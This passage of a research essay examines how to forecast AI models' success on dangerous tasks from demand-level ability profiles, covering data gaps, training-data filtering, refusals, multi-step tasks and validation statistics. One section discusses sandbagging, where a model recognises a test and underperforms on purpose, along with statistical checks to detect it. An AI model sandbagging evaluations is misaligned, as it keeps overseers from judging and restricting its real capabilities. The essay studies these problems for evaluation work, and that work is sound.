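ADeLe has 16,108 questions for about 100 trillion possible combinations of demand levels. That ratio exaggerates how sparse the coverage is, because most combinations never occur in real tasks, but the questions are also bunched together. To make a smaller version of ADeLe, Zhou and colleagues compared each question with the ten whose demands were most similar, and marked it as redundant if the average squared distance to those ten was below 0.21. Levels are whole numbers, so at least eight of the ten must have had the same 18 scores as the question being compared. They then deleted 90% of the marked questions, leaving 6,179 in total, which implies that they had marked roughly 11,000, or two-thirds of the original set.

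Some scales have few questions at high levels. According to the ADeLe Team's counts, 1,390 questions score 5+ for applied sciences and 699 for natural sciences, but only 48 do for volume and 23 for identifying relevant information. A long scientific project combines top-level science with top-level volume, but at most 48 questions can do so, and the true number is probably much smaller.

A random forest still produces a forecast for such a task, and the evaluator can't tell from the number alone that the task lies outside the range of the data. Suppose a model solves 80% of questions at level 3 of some demand, 60% at level 4 and 40% at level 5. A decision tree in the forest can separate these groups, but its last split will be something like "level above 4". Every task above that split gets the same forecast of 40%, and so would a task at level 7 if raters could assign that level. A logistic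 curve through the same three points keeps falling and gives about 10% at level 7. The curve could also be wrong, since no data show that the decline continues at the same rate. But if the model is less likely to succeed at harder tasks, the forest's forecast of 40% must be too high.

The same thing happens with a missing combination, even if each level is common on its own. Suppose a model solves 70% of short questions that need expert knowledge, and the only long tasks in the data need little expertise. Every task in the branch for expert knowledge is then short, so the program doesn't split that branch by length. It therefore predicts a 70% chance of success even on a project that needs expert knowledge and takes weeks.

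A gap can also make the forecast too low. Suppose every question in the data that needs expert chemistry also needs difficult mathematics, and the model fails most of them because of the mathematics. The forecast would then be that the model fails at a dangerous task that needs the chemistry but not the mathematics, even though it might well succeed.

Zhou and colleagues propose adding benchmarks with "purer" questions, which make only a few demands each. These would help an assessor separate the effect of chemistry from the effect of mathematics. Evaluators could also write safe questions that match the demand profile of the dangerous task, which takes less work than covering the whole space of demand profiles.

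Evaluators could check how far a dangerous task lies from the nearest questions in their data by using the distance measure that Zhou and colleagues used to find redundant questions. If the ten nearest questions each differ from the task by several levels on several scales, the forecast is little better than a guess, and the evaluator should report it as one. A short distance is weaker evidence that the forecast is reliable, because the measure covers only the demands that somebody rated.

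### Tasks above the top level

The scales stop at 5+, so a task that one person in ten thousand can do may get the same score as a task that nobody has ever done. An assessor then forecasts both from the model's success rate on ADeLe's 5+ questions. Those questions come from ordinary benchmarks with known answers, and most are presumably at level 5 or not far above it. The forecast will therefore be too high for a much harder dangerous task.

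An evaluator could try to avoid this by using the model's characteristic curve, which continues past level 5. But for strong models, the curve's shape above that level depends heavily on an invented point that Zhou and colleagues place at level 20.

The placement of the invented point can change the forecast a lot. Suppose a model solves 95% of the questions at every level from 1 to 5, so the results don't show where its success ends. With these same results, a least-squares fit gives the model an ability of about 10 if the invented point is at level 20, but just under 7 if it is at level 10. For a task at level 8, the predicted chance of success is just over 70% with the first fit and about 13% with the second.

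The example is extreme, and the assumed point matters much less for most of the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested. But newer models are stronger, and evaluators care most about the strongest. The assumed point could make forecasts for those models too high or too low, depending on where they actually stop succeeding.

Zhou and colleagues plan to extend the scales with a second rubric. Raters would still use the present rubric, which runs from 0 to 5+, and then apply the new one only to tasks rated 5+, placing them between 5 and 10+. The old scores would stay valid. They prefer this to a single rubric from 0 to 10, which they think would be too hard for even the best human and machine raters to use. They also suggest adding harder questions, including less adversarial versions of those in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult expert questions.

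A second rubric would certainly help at levels 6 and 7. Above that, it is hard to see what would define the levels. The rule of thumb behind the scales is that one person in ten million could solve a task at level 8, and one in a billion, or about eight people alive today, could solve a task at level 10. Evaluators therefore cannot check whether a task belongs at level 9 or level 10 by testing people. They would have to justify the upper levels by showing that they predict how often models succeed, which requires many safe tasks that are just as hard.

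### Abilities and conditions that the scales leave out

No scale covers long-term planning, choosing and operating tools, or working with one's hands. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics don't fully cover abilities such as navigation and leave out abilities needed by robots and by systems that process images or sound.

Specialist tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down, is also missing. A bread recipe can tell a beginner to knead the dough until it is elastic, but the beginner still has to learn what elastic dough feels like. A rater who scored the recipe from its text would rate its demands as low throughout, yet many beginners would still bake a bad loaf. The same problem is more serious in laboratory work.

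The forecast will be too high if a dangerous task needs an unscored ability in which the model, or the person it is helping, is weak. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *Deep Ignorance* about WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge. They say it measures factual knowledge and doesn't directly evaluate a model's ability to cause biological harm, which may also require interpreting images and using tools.

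The ADeLe Team has a partial reply, having found that the initial choice of scales matters little as long as researchers then build predictive models to see which scales help. If planning mattered a lot and no scale covered it, forecasts for tasks that need planning would be visibly wrong, and researchers would know to add a planning scale. An unscored ability may also be correlated with a scored one. For instance, long tasks usually need more planning, so the volume scale may already capture part of the effect of planning.

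Errors on safe tasks can reveal that an ability matters only if the tasks differ in how much of it they require. None of ADeLe's questions requires anybody to handle equipment, so its results could not show that manual skill matters. A correlation that holds among safe questions also may not hold for the dangerous task. I expect planning to be easier to cover than tacit skill, because researchers can build safe agent tasks that require planning, while measuring tacit skill takes people and laboratories.

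#### A model with more help than it had in the test

A forecast can also be too low if the tests leave out conditions that would be present in actual use. A model that does badly at long multiplication may do it perfectly once it can run a program, so an ability profile measured without tools would lead to too low a forecast for a user who supplies them.

The amount of thinking allowed also matters. Zhou and colleagues ran OpenAI's o1 at "low" reasoning effort and limited most of the other models to 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) per answer. Someone with a single dangerous goal has no reason to accept such limits. A profile used in a safety forecast should come from the model at its highest effort setting, with the tools that a determined user would have, even if this means testing it on fewer questions.

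### Gaps left by filtered training data

For a forecast to carry over, a model must know about as much about the dangerous subject as its knowledge of the wider field would suggest. Developers can deliberately make this untrue by removing hazardous material from the model's training text.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested how well filtering training data can remove a model's ability in one subject without harming its ability in others. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models were too small to show real dangerous capabilities. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on web text, in some cases after removing the medical words and phrases. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, but did not do noticeably worse than a model trained on the unfiltered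 text on questions about biology, other sciences and the humanities.

The gap grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents, a much less precise method, reduced performance only to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The trend suggests larger gaps for frontier models, but they are far larger than any of these models, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues.

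O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. In the strictest version, they removed about 8% of the main training set. The filtered models did no better than chance on 1,076 questions from WMDP-Bio, but showed no apparent loss of general abilities outside biology.

In the original multiple-choice version of those questions, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and O'Brien and colleagues had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50%. That version can hardly distinguish knowledge from a shortcut like this. They therefore also scored each answer separately, by the probability the model assigned to it, so that the model could not compare the options. The chance-level result is much more convincing because it comes from this second version.

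Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. This reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a random baseline and preserved beneficial capabilities. The three experiments used different models, filters and tests, so the difference in effect size is hard to interpret.

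#### Why a broad score misses the gap

A score for natural sciences averages over many topics. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 science questions correctly, and 20 of them concern a topic that its developer then filters out of the training data. If the model falls to 25% on those 20, its overall score drops only to 78.9%. The ability profile would look the same, and a forecast for a task that depends on the missing topic would be far too high.

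The atypicality scale doesn't solve this, because raters give each task one score that applies to every model. A task that is typical for other models is atypical for one trained without the relevant pages.

With filtering, two versions of a model can also have nearly the same profile but very different hazardous abilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a related technique that stores the knowledge behind a dual-use capability (one with both legitimate and harmful uses) in a small set of a model's parameters. The developer can delete those parameters before release and give the complete version only to trusted users. A forecast for the public version would then be little help in predicting what a thief could do with the complete one.

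Evaluators can't always tell whether this problem applies. Rathi and Radford report that most frontier developers do some basic filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that developers who mentioned filtering for harmful content gave no precise details of what they had removed or how well the filtering had worked. A regulator who relies on forecasts should ask for those details.

#### How the missing knowledge can come back

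The gap may not last once a user gives the model the relevant information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models performed well when given the relevant summary with each question. This was an easy test, because the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the summary. It shows that the models could read and use the information, but not whether they could combine many such sources over a long project.

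Further training can also restore some of what filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted this unusually well, through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of related text. Filtering looks less durable in Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left viral genomes out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites work by Black and colleagues (2025) showing that further training on those genomes can improve some of Evo 2's dual-use capabilities.

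So an evaluator who finds a gap should be careful about lowering the forecast. The broad science score gives too high a forecast for the model on its own, but a forecast based on the gap could be too low if a user can find the missing papers or retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues add that when hazardous information is easy to find with a search tool, the model may offer limited uplift, since people could use the same tool themselves. This applies to finding the information, but a model with strong general science could still help a lot with understanding it.

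This problem is fairly easy to check, unlike most in this section. Asking knowledge questions about a dangerous subject is much safer than running the full task, and tests such as WMDP already exist. An evaluator can compare the model's score on them with the score its general science ability would predict. A large shortfall suggests filtering, provided the model is answering as well as it can.

### From single steps to whole tasks

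Many dangerous tasks are long. Evaluators can rate such a task as a whole, using the volume scale to account for its length, or split it into steps, forecast each one and combine the results.

Rating the whole task is simpler, but ADeLe has few questions that rate high on volume, and those call for a single response. An agent that can check its work as it goes would accumulate fewer errors, so a forecast of its success based on those questions could be too low.

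Splitting the task into steps makes each step more like the short questions in the data. The difficulty is then combining the steps' chances of success into a chance for the whole task. Ten independent steps with a 90% chance each, as in the earlier example, give a 35% chance of completing the task. If the agent can retry each failed step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail. Each step's chance of success rises to 1 − 0.1², or 99%, and the chance for the whole task rises to 90%.

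Small errors in the forecasts for individual steps compound into a large error for the whole task. ADeLe's average calibration error on held-out benchmarks was about 0.04. Without retries, the task would succeed 54% of the time if the true chance for every step were 94% instead of 90%, and 22% of the time if it were 86%.

The assumptions about how steps fail matter even more. In every row of the table, a step's average chance of succeeding on the first attempt is about 90%, except where a person takes over a step.

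| How the ten steps work | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| Independent failures, no retries | 35% |
| One retry for every failed step | 90% |
| One retry, but the agent notices only half of its failures | 57% |
| One retry, but half of the failures would recur however often the agent tried | 58% |
| A single cause behind all the failures, no retries | 90% |
| Nine steps at 99% and one at 10%, no retries | 9% |
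| The same, but a person reliably does the hard step | 91% |

#### Feedback

A retry helps only if the agent notices that a step failed. Software usually gives quick feedback, because a program crashes or fails a test. In a laboratory, a mistake on the first day may show up only weeks later, when it is too late to tell which step caused it. If the agent notices half of its failures, a step succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.945, and the task succeeds with probability 57%.

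An evaluator will underestimate an agent that gets good feedback if they ignore retries, and overestimate an agent that gets little feedback if they assume it can repair every failure. Some failures also prevent a second attempt, for instance by using up a scarce material or alerting the people defending a network.

#### Shared causes of failure

Failures are often related, and the effect depends on what they have in common. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of understanding the method behind the whole project, and completes all ten steps if it does and none if it doesn't. Its chance of finishing is then 90% without any retries. Multiplying the 90% chances for the ten steps would give 35%, which is far too low.

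If repeated failures at the same step share a cause, the forecast will instead be too high. A model that misunderstands a procedure will probably misunderstand it again. If half of the failures are of this kind, one retry per step raises the chance of finishing to only 58%, and even unlimited retries would raise it to only 60%, far below the forecast of 90%.

Evaluators can measure both effects on safe agent tasks. They can run the same agent several times on each task to see how often a second attempt succeeds after a first one fails, and record the result of every step to see whether failures cluster in the same runs. METR already runs agents several times on each of its tasks, so some of the data for the first measurement should exist.

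#### Human help

Averages over steps also hide bottlenecks. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time on nine steps of a task and 10% of the time on the tenth. Its average is 90%, but it completes the whole task only 9% of the time. An evaluator who measured only the average would forecast 35% (0.9 to the tenth power).

A user can remove a bottleneck like this. If the hard step requires manual skill and the user has it, the chance of success rises from 9% to 91% with no change in the model. A forecast for the model alone would be far too low for that user. The same model could be nearly useless to a user who lacks the skill. This would fit the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which the group with AI models was ahead at most steps but no more likely to finish the core tasks.

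People can also make the result worse by misreading or overruling correct advice. An evaluator may therefore need separate forecasts for a novice, a trained scientist and an agent working alone.

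## Can refusals or deliberate underperformance distort the profile?

Evaluators build an ability profile from recorded successes, and a model succeeds only if it can do the task and tries to. Suppose two models each get 40% of a set of chemistry questions right, but one attempts every question while the other refuses half and gets 80% of the rest right. The model that refuses could be far more useful to someone who finds a way past its refusals.

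### Refusals scored as failures

Counting refusals as failures can lower an ability estimate a lot. Suppose a model's success curve for natural sciences has a slope of 1 and crosses 50% at level 4.3. If the model refuses 40% of the questions at every level, its recorded success rate crosses 50% at level 2.7 instead. For a task at level 4, the forecast drops from 57% to 34%, although the model's ability in natural sciences has not changed.

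Zhou and colleagues graded every answer as a success or a failure, with no separate category for refusals. This probably did little harm, because ADeLe consists of ordinary exam and benchmark questions. To fill the gaps in the data, evaluators would need to add questions closer to a dangerous subject, and refusals would then matter more.

Even harmless proxy tasks can trigger refusals. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for common factors in the results of eight safety benchmarks, using the 134 of their 192 models with complete enough results. Three factors explained 77% of the variance between models: refusal strictness, truthfulness and what they call contextual harm. Models that scored high on refusing harmful requests tended to score low on answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Proxy tasks are therefore most likely to underestimate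 the strictest models.

Refusals can distort the profile even when the evaluator leaves them out of the calculation, because a model may refuse the questions it finds hardest. Suppose a model answers 45 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and refuses 40. Its success rate is 45% if refusals count as failures and 75% if the evaluator ignores them. If the model could have answered every question it refused, its true success rate is 85%. An evaluator who can't remove the refusals should at least report the range from 45% to 85%.

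It is better to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Developers can switch off the filters around a model, as they did for the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and can train a separate version to comply with every request. That training might also change the model's abilities, so evaluators should check that both versions do equally well on ordinary questions.

Evaluators also need to know what counts as success in a published score. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fit the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks, including 1,273 questions from WMDP-Bio. They count a correct answer to these questions as unsafe behaviour, as Ai2 did with BenchMIRT. Reversing the scores wouldn't turn them into a measure of ability, because a model that withholds an answer would still get the same score as one that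 doesn't know it.

### Reasoning budget, tools and scaffold

A profile describes a model under particular test settings. Zhou and colleagues ran o1 at low reasoning effort, which may have lowered its estimated abilities. They also allowed reasoning models 16,384 tokens per answer but limited the other models to 2,000. This difference could account for some of the reasoning models' advantage, though it would matter little if the other models rarely reached their limit.

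Test settings can change some ability estimates more than others. If a model runs out of tokens before answering, the grader normally records a failure. This happens most on long problems, so a low token limit lowers the estimates for reasoning and volume more than the estimate for knowledge. A search tool mainly helps with knowledge, while a scaffold that keeps notes helps most on tasks with many steps. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a missing tool by adding the same amount to every ability estimate.

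A model can also change while keeping its name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent the same truthfulness questions to one commercial service twice, two months apart. The graded results differed on 33.6% of the questions. The researchers estimated that ordinary variation would account for 2.0%, so they concluded that the model's behaviour had changed. But ordinary variation can be much larger. Across the services they checked, repeated runs differed on a median of 2.8% of the items in one benchmark and 25% in the truthfulness benchmark, where the automatic grader was sensitive to small differences in wording. Evaluators need repeated runs with the same grader to tell a changed model from noise.

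An evaluator's report should count refusals, empty replies and unfinished answers separately from wrong answers. It should also give the exact model version, the provider, the date, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) and any filters. The test settings should include the reasoning effort, token limit, tools, scaffold and number of attempts.

To compare two models fairly, an evaluator would give both the same budget and tools. A safety forecast instead needs each model's best settings, even if these differ.

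### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer might arrange it so that a model looks too weak to need restrictions, or a model might underperform because it recognises the test and expects a high score to have consequences. In either case, the forecast would be too low.

Zhou and colleagues warn that a malicious provider could use their public rubrics to give a capable model a believable profile of errors. They add that a provider could also use the rubrics legitimately, to make a model decline tasks above a chosen level of demand. Keeping the rubrics secret would have a serious drawback, since outsiders could no longer check the ratings or apply the rubrics to new tasks. Keeping some of the test questions secret would have a smaller drawback, but it would give only partial protection because the rubrics work on any question.

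#### Improbable patterns of answers

Item response theory provides one check. Once evaluators have estimated a model's ability, they can calculate how probable its whole pattern of answers is. Suppose a model's chances of solving four items are 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%. The probability that it solves the two easy items and fails the two hard ones is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 40%. The probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.09%. Both patterns give a score of two out of four, but the second is suspicious.

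Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this check on models they had instructed to be unusually cautious, either throughout a test or only on some items. They set the threshold so that the check flagged 10% of 171 models answering normally. When the models changed their behaviour only on some items, the check flagged at least 80% of the runs under every version of the instruction. But each of these rates comes from only 10 or 11 runs, and the lowest, eight out of ten, is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%.

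A false-alarm rate of 10% is also high if sandbagging is rare. Suppose five of 100 models sandbag and the check catches four of them. It would also flag nine or ten of the other 95, so most of the flagged models would not be sandbagging. Real models also have uneven strengths, so a model's pattern of results can look odd even when it isn't sandbagging. A flag justifies examining a model more closely but does not prove that the model is sandbagging.

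#### Uniform underperformance

The check flagged only 35% of the runs in which models changed their behaviour on every item. A model that underperforms evenly still does better on easy items than on hard ones, as a weaker model would. If the model in the example solves only the easiest of the four items, its estimated ability falls, and its answers are the most probable pattern for that lower ability, so nothing in them looks wrong.

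To detect this, evaluators need an estimate of the model's ability from an earlier test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated each model's position from 40 items and compared it with the earlier value. The comparison flagged 84% of the uniform runs, in which the median shift was 1.69 units. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of the runs of each kind, though using both will usually produce more false alarms than using one.

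The comparison works only if the model performed honestly the first time. A new model has no earlier estimate to compare against, and dangerous-capability assessments usually take place before release. Evaluators could instead compare the new model with its predecessor and look for a subject in which it got worse while improving elsewhere. But filtering that subject out of the training data would produce the same pattern, so evaluators would have to ask about the data before drawing a conclusion.

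These detection rates may not carry over to tests of dangerous ability. The items measured refusal, and a refusal counted as the right answer, so the instructed models looked safer rather than less able. The same mathematics would apply to deliberate mistakes in chemistry, but the patterns of answers might be quite different. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used prompts to change the models' behaviour, and say their experiments don't show that the checks would catch a model trained to evade them.

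*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that deliberate underperformance could not be reliably detected from a model's outside behaviour alone, but that training the models on correct demonstrations recovered their hidden performance. For a dangerous task, evaluators would have to train the model on demonstrations of safe proxy tasks and hope the recovery extended to the dangerous one.

### Putting propensities on a scale

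Researchers have also begun to measure propensities directly. A higher level of an ability never makes success less likely, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A model that is too cautious takes the $10, and one that is too reckless takes the 1% chance of $500.

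They therefore give each item a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply two logistic curves:

P = Aσ(a(θ − l))σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the model's propensity (in this case, risk aversion), a sets how steep the curves are, and A scales the result so that it peaks at 1 midway between the limits. In the example, the limits are −3 and 1, and their method gives a = 1.65 and A = 1.08 for a band of this width and a basic slope of 1. With these values, a model at −1 is certain to choose well, one at 1 has a 54% chance, and one at 3 has a 4% chance. If there is no upper limit, the second curve disappears and the formula becomes the two-parameter model, so ability is a special case in which having more never lowers the chance of success.

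One of their scales measures the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. A model that scores too high gives confident wrong answers. One that scores too low may withhold correct answers it could give, which makes it appear less knowledgeable than it is in an ability test, even though it never refuses on safety grounds.

Adding propensities improves forecasts slightly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues rated questions from six of ADeLe's benchmarks for three propensities and added these ratings to the 18 demand ratings. On held-out benchmarks, AUROC rose by 0.019 on average, with gains for ten of 12 models. On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. The researchers expect propensities to matter more for agents on long tasks and in social settings, but haven't tested this.

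A measured propensity also depends heavily on the prompt. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instructed 12 models to adopt different levels of four propensities. For most combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the requested and measured levels was at least 0.9. A model's reluctance under the evaluator's prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how it would behave under someone else's.

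In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) separate willingness from ability in another way. They give an agent a task and two tools, one safe and one harmful, and tell it that either tool can complete the task. Using the harmful tool takes no special skill, so the agent's choice reflects its willingness. The safe tool always returns an error, so a high score also partly reflects persistence with the task.

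These tests measure how often agents choose the harmful tool, and that rate varies with the test conditions. OpenAI's o4-mini chose it 15.8% of the time when its name sounded harmful and 59.3% when its name sounded harmless, even though the tool's function and the warnings about it were the same. Like an average benchmark score, the rate depends on the mix of scenarios, so it doesn't show how the model would behave in a new one.

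A scale with rated items could in principle make that prediction. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released rubrics for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power and conformity, along with 8,376 artificial test items in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. One language model wrote each item to have two particular limits, and another rated the limits without seeing the intended ones. Both limits matched exactly for 30.5% of the items and were within one level for 83.2%, on a scale with only seven levels. Romero and colleagues didn't use the items to measure any model's propensities, so these results only check the items themselves. For now, evaluators who want to know what a model can do are better off removing its refusals before the test than correcting for them afterwards with a propensity score.

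## How could a forecast be validated and used if the dangerous task is never run?

Researchers cannot directly check a forecast about a dangerous task that is never run, but they can test the forecasting method on other tasks. The test is more informative when those tasks closely resemble the dangerous one. How accurate the method must be depends on how the forecast will be used. An evaluator deciding which tests to run first can accept much larger errors than someone deciding whether to release a model.

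### Ways to test the method

The easiest test is to withhold a whole field, which is stricter than withholding one benchmark. For example, researchers could fit an assessor on every subject except cybersecurity, then forecast a model's results on security tasks that they can run in an isolated network. Accurate forecasts would show that demand ratings can predict success in a subject the assessor wasn't fitted on, which researchers have to assume when they forecast a dangerous task. But if the results already exist, researchers can keep adjusting the method until its forecasts match them, perhaps without noticing.

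Registering forecasts in advance prevents this. Before a new model's release, evaluators would run it on safe questions, fit the assessor and register forecasts for a second set of tasks on which nobody has yet tested the model. Vaccaro and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to host a secure register for uplift trials, with restricted access and an independent review of the methods before data collection begins. The same register could hold forecasts. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) recommends double-blind testing, in which evaluators cannot directly access the model's parameters and the developer doesn't know which tests they run. A developer who doesn't know the second set of tasks cannot train the model on it.

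Both designs may rely on tasks much easier than the dangerous one. Evaluators could instead build a series of safe tasks whose demand profiles get closer to that of the dangerous task, and forecast performance on each task from results on the earlier ones. Suppose the forecasts are off by 3 percentage points on the first task, 5 on the second and 9 on the third. An error well above 9 points on the dangerous task would not be surprising. If the error stayed near 3 points throughout the series, forecasting the dangerous task would look less risky, though even the last safe task would lack whatever makes the real one too dangerous to run. The later tasks in the series should be agent tasks, since *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, considers a test of hazardous knowledge a weak check on what an agent can do.

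Governments could run more dangerous tests than companies or universities can. A national laboratory could attack copies of critical systems that no company would share with a university. Outside researchers would submit sealed forecasts, and the laboratory would publish only how accurate they were, which would reveal little about the tasks. Governments still could not run some tasks, because the treaties against biological and chemical weapons bind them too.

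Real incidents provide the only direct evidence about dangerous tasks, but they are a poor test of a forecast. Suppose a forecast gives a 1% chance of success per attempt and the true chance is 5%. If ten people each try once, the chance that they all fail is 90% under the forecast and 60% under the true rate, so a year without incidents hardly distinguishes the two. Nobody knows how many people actually tried or how many the safeguards stopped. A high forecast may also lead the developer to add safeguards that prevent an incident, which makes the forecast look like a false alarm. But one confirmed success would refute a forecast that the model could not do the task.

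### Measuring how close a proxy is

A ladder needs some measure of how close two tasks are. Vaccaro and colleagues sketch one that scores each task on 18 dimensions, different from ADeLe's 18. Four are cognitive, such as complexity; six concern knowledge; four concern resources, such as tools; and four concern risk, such as how easily others could detect the activity. If vᵢₖ is task i's score on dimension k and wₖ is that dimension's weight, the similarity of tasks i and j is

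S = Σ wₖvᵢₖvⱼₖ / (Σ wₖvᵢₖ × Σ wₖvⱼₖ)

A logistic curve converts S into the probability that the proxy is valid, meaning that uplift on the proxy correlates well enough with uplift on the target. In the biosecurity example, S is 0.78, so the probability is σ(0.75 + 1.59 × 0.78), or 88%.

They offered the index as an illustration and assumed the numbers in the curve, so it needs work before anyone relies on it. With these numbers, a proxy with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of being valid. The index also has a more basic problem, which is that it ignores how demanding a task is. Halving all of a task's scores halves both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so S stays the same. A school experiment could therefore count as being as similar to a dangerous project as professional work with the same mix of demands. The squared distance that Zhou and colleagues use to find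 redundant questions avoids this because it compares levels.

The four risk dimensions also don't belong in a forecast of success, because they mostly describe a task's consequences rather than its difficulty. The proxy and the target in the example differ most on these dimensions.

Researchers would estimate the curve from real data by measuring uplift on both tasks in many pairs. Both tasks in every pair must therefore be safe enough to run, so applying the curve to a dangerous target is again an extrapolation.

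#### Is an R² of 0.25 enough?

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a proxy if its out-of-sample R² is above 0.25, but their appendix requires only a correlation of 0.25, which gives an R² of about 0.06 when squared.

Neither bar is high enough for decisions about severe harm. Suppose success rates on the target task vary between models with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A proxy with an R² of 0.25 would reduce the typical forecast error to 20 × √0.75, or about 17 points. Reducing it to 5 points would require an R² of about 0.94.

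The bar also looks low if a regulator uses the proxy to pick out the most capable models. Suppose the regulator flags the top tenth of models by proxy results, and both sets of results follow a bell curve. The table shows what share of the truly most capable tenth the regulator would catch.

| Correlation between proxy and target | R² | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 19% |
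| 0.5 | 0.25 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 69% |

At the suggested bar, an R² of 0.25, the regulator would miss about two-thirds of the models that matter most. Vaccaro and colleagues take that figure from behavioural science, where weak predictors are common, and it is reasonable for deciding which proxies deserve more research. For a release decision, evaluators should count large underestimates directly, because R² gives equal weight to underestimates and overestimates of the same size.

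### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Trials with people can take months, and developers release models much faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose predicting a new model's uplift from trials of older ones. They define uplift, U, as people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it, and fit a regression:

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a model's score on one public benchmark, and its β is the change in uplift associated with one more point on that benchmark. Evaluators would choose different benchmarks for each field, such as graduate-level exams for biology. They would run human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift crossed a threshold.

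There is far too little data to fit this regression today. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published studies of harmful tasks, and only five of them report uplift ratios, nine in total across several tasks. Two of the studies have the same task description and model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but found uplifts of 2.1 and 1.5. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credits only one of seven developers with a human uplift trial, which had groups of 8 to 10 people. Even the much larger laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would add only one data point, because it tested several models together.

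A ratio also hides the absolute risk. U is 5 whether a model raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 15% to 75%. When nobody succeeds without the model, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. But in a small trial, an infinite U could easily be due to chance. If 5% of people can do a task unaided, a group of eight will include no successes 66% of the time.

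They recommend trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, such as a fivefold uplift. This takes about 80 people per group if 5% of people succeed unaided, and about 470 if only 1% do.

### How many safe tasks would a test need?

Suppose evaluators collect safe tasks that the assessor expects a model to fail, then run the model once on each. Each success counts as a miss, because the forecast underestimated the model. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no misses in 59 independent trials would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. If evaluators see no misses, they can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 trials without a miss, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is also just under 5%.

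| Misses observed | Trials for a 5% bound | Trials for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |

These trial counts are minimums, and a good method could still fail the test. A method with a true miss rate of 0.5% would complete 299 trials without a miss only 22% of the time. Evaluators should therefore plan for more trials and decide beforehand how many misses they will accept.

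The bound is also an average. If the model had a 15% chance of success on one task in twenty and no chance on the rest, the average miss rate would be 0.75%, which is below 1%, but the dangerous task might be one of those with a 15% chance.

#### Why related tasks count for fewer

The arithmetic is valid only if each trial provides new information. Ten versions of one hacking challenge do not meet this condition, because whatever makes the forecast right or wrong for one probably does the same for the others. If the challenge requires an ability that no rubric covers, the forecast may be wrong on all ten.

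Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in each family and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a family. For 300 tasks in 30 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 tasks therefore count as about 55 independent ones, which is too few even for the 5% bound.

The number of separate fields or sources matters more than the number of questions for learning how often the method fails on a new kind of task. ADeLe has 16,108 questions, but its benchmarks come from only nine papers. Even if an assessor forecast results for all nine sources without a serious underestimate, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure on a tenth would be 28%.

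Evaluators could get more independent tasks by pooling results from different developers. Jin and colleagues point out that existing tests of dangerous capabilities are specific to one developer, cover a single capability, or report separate measurements that nobody can combine into one profile. A common format for tasks and results would therefore help evaluators validate forecasts as well as compare models.

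### When should a forecast trigger action?

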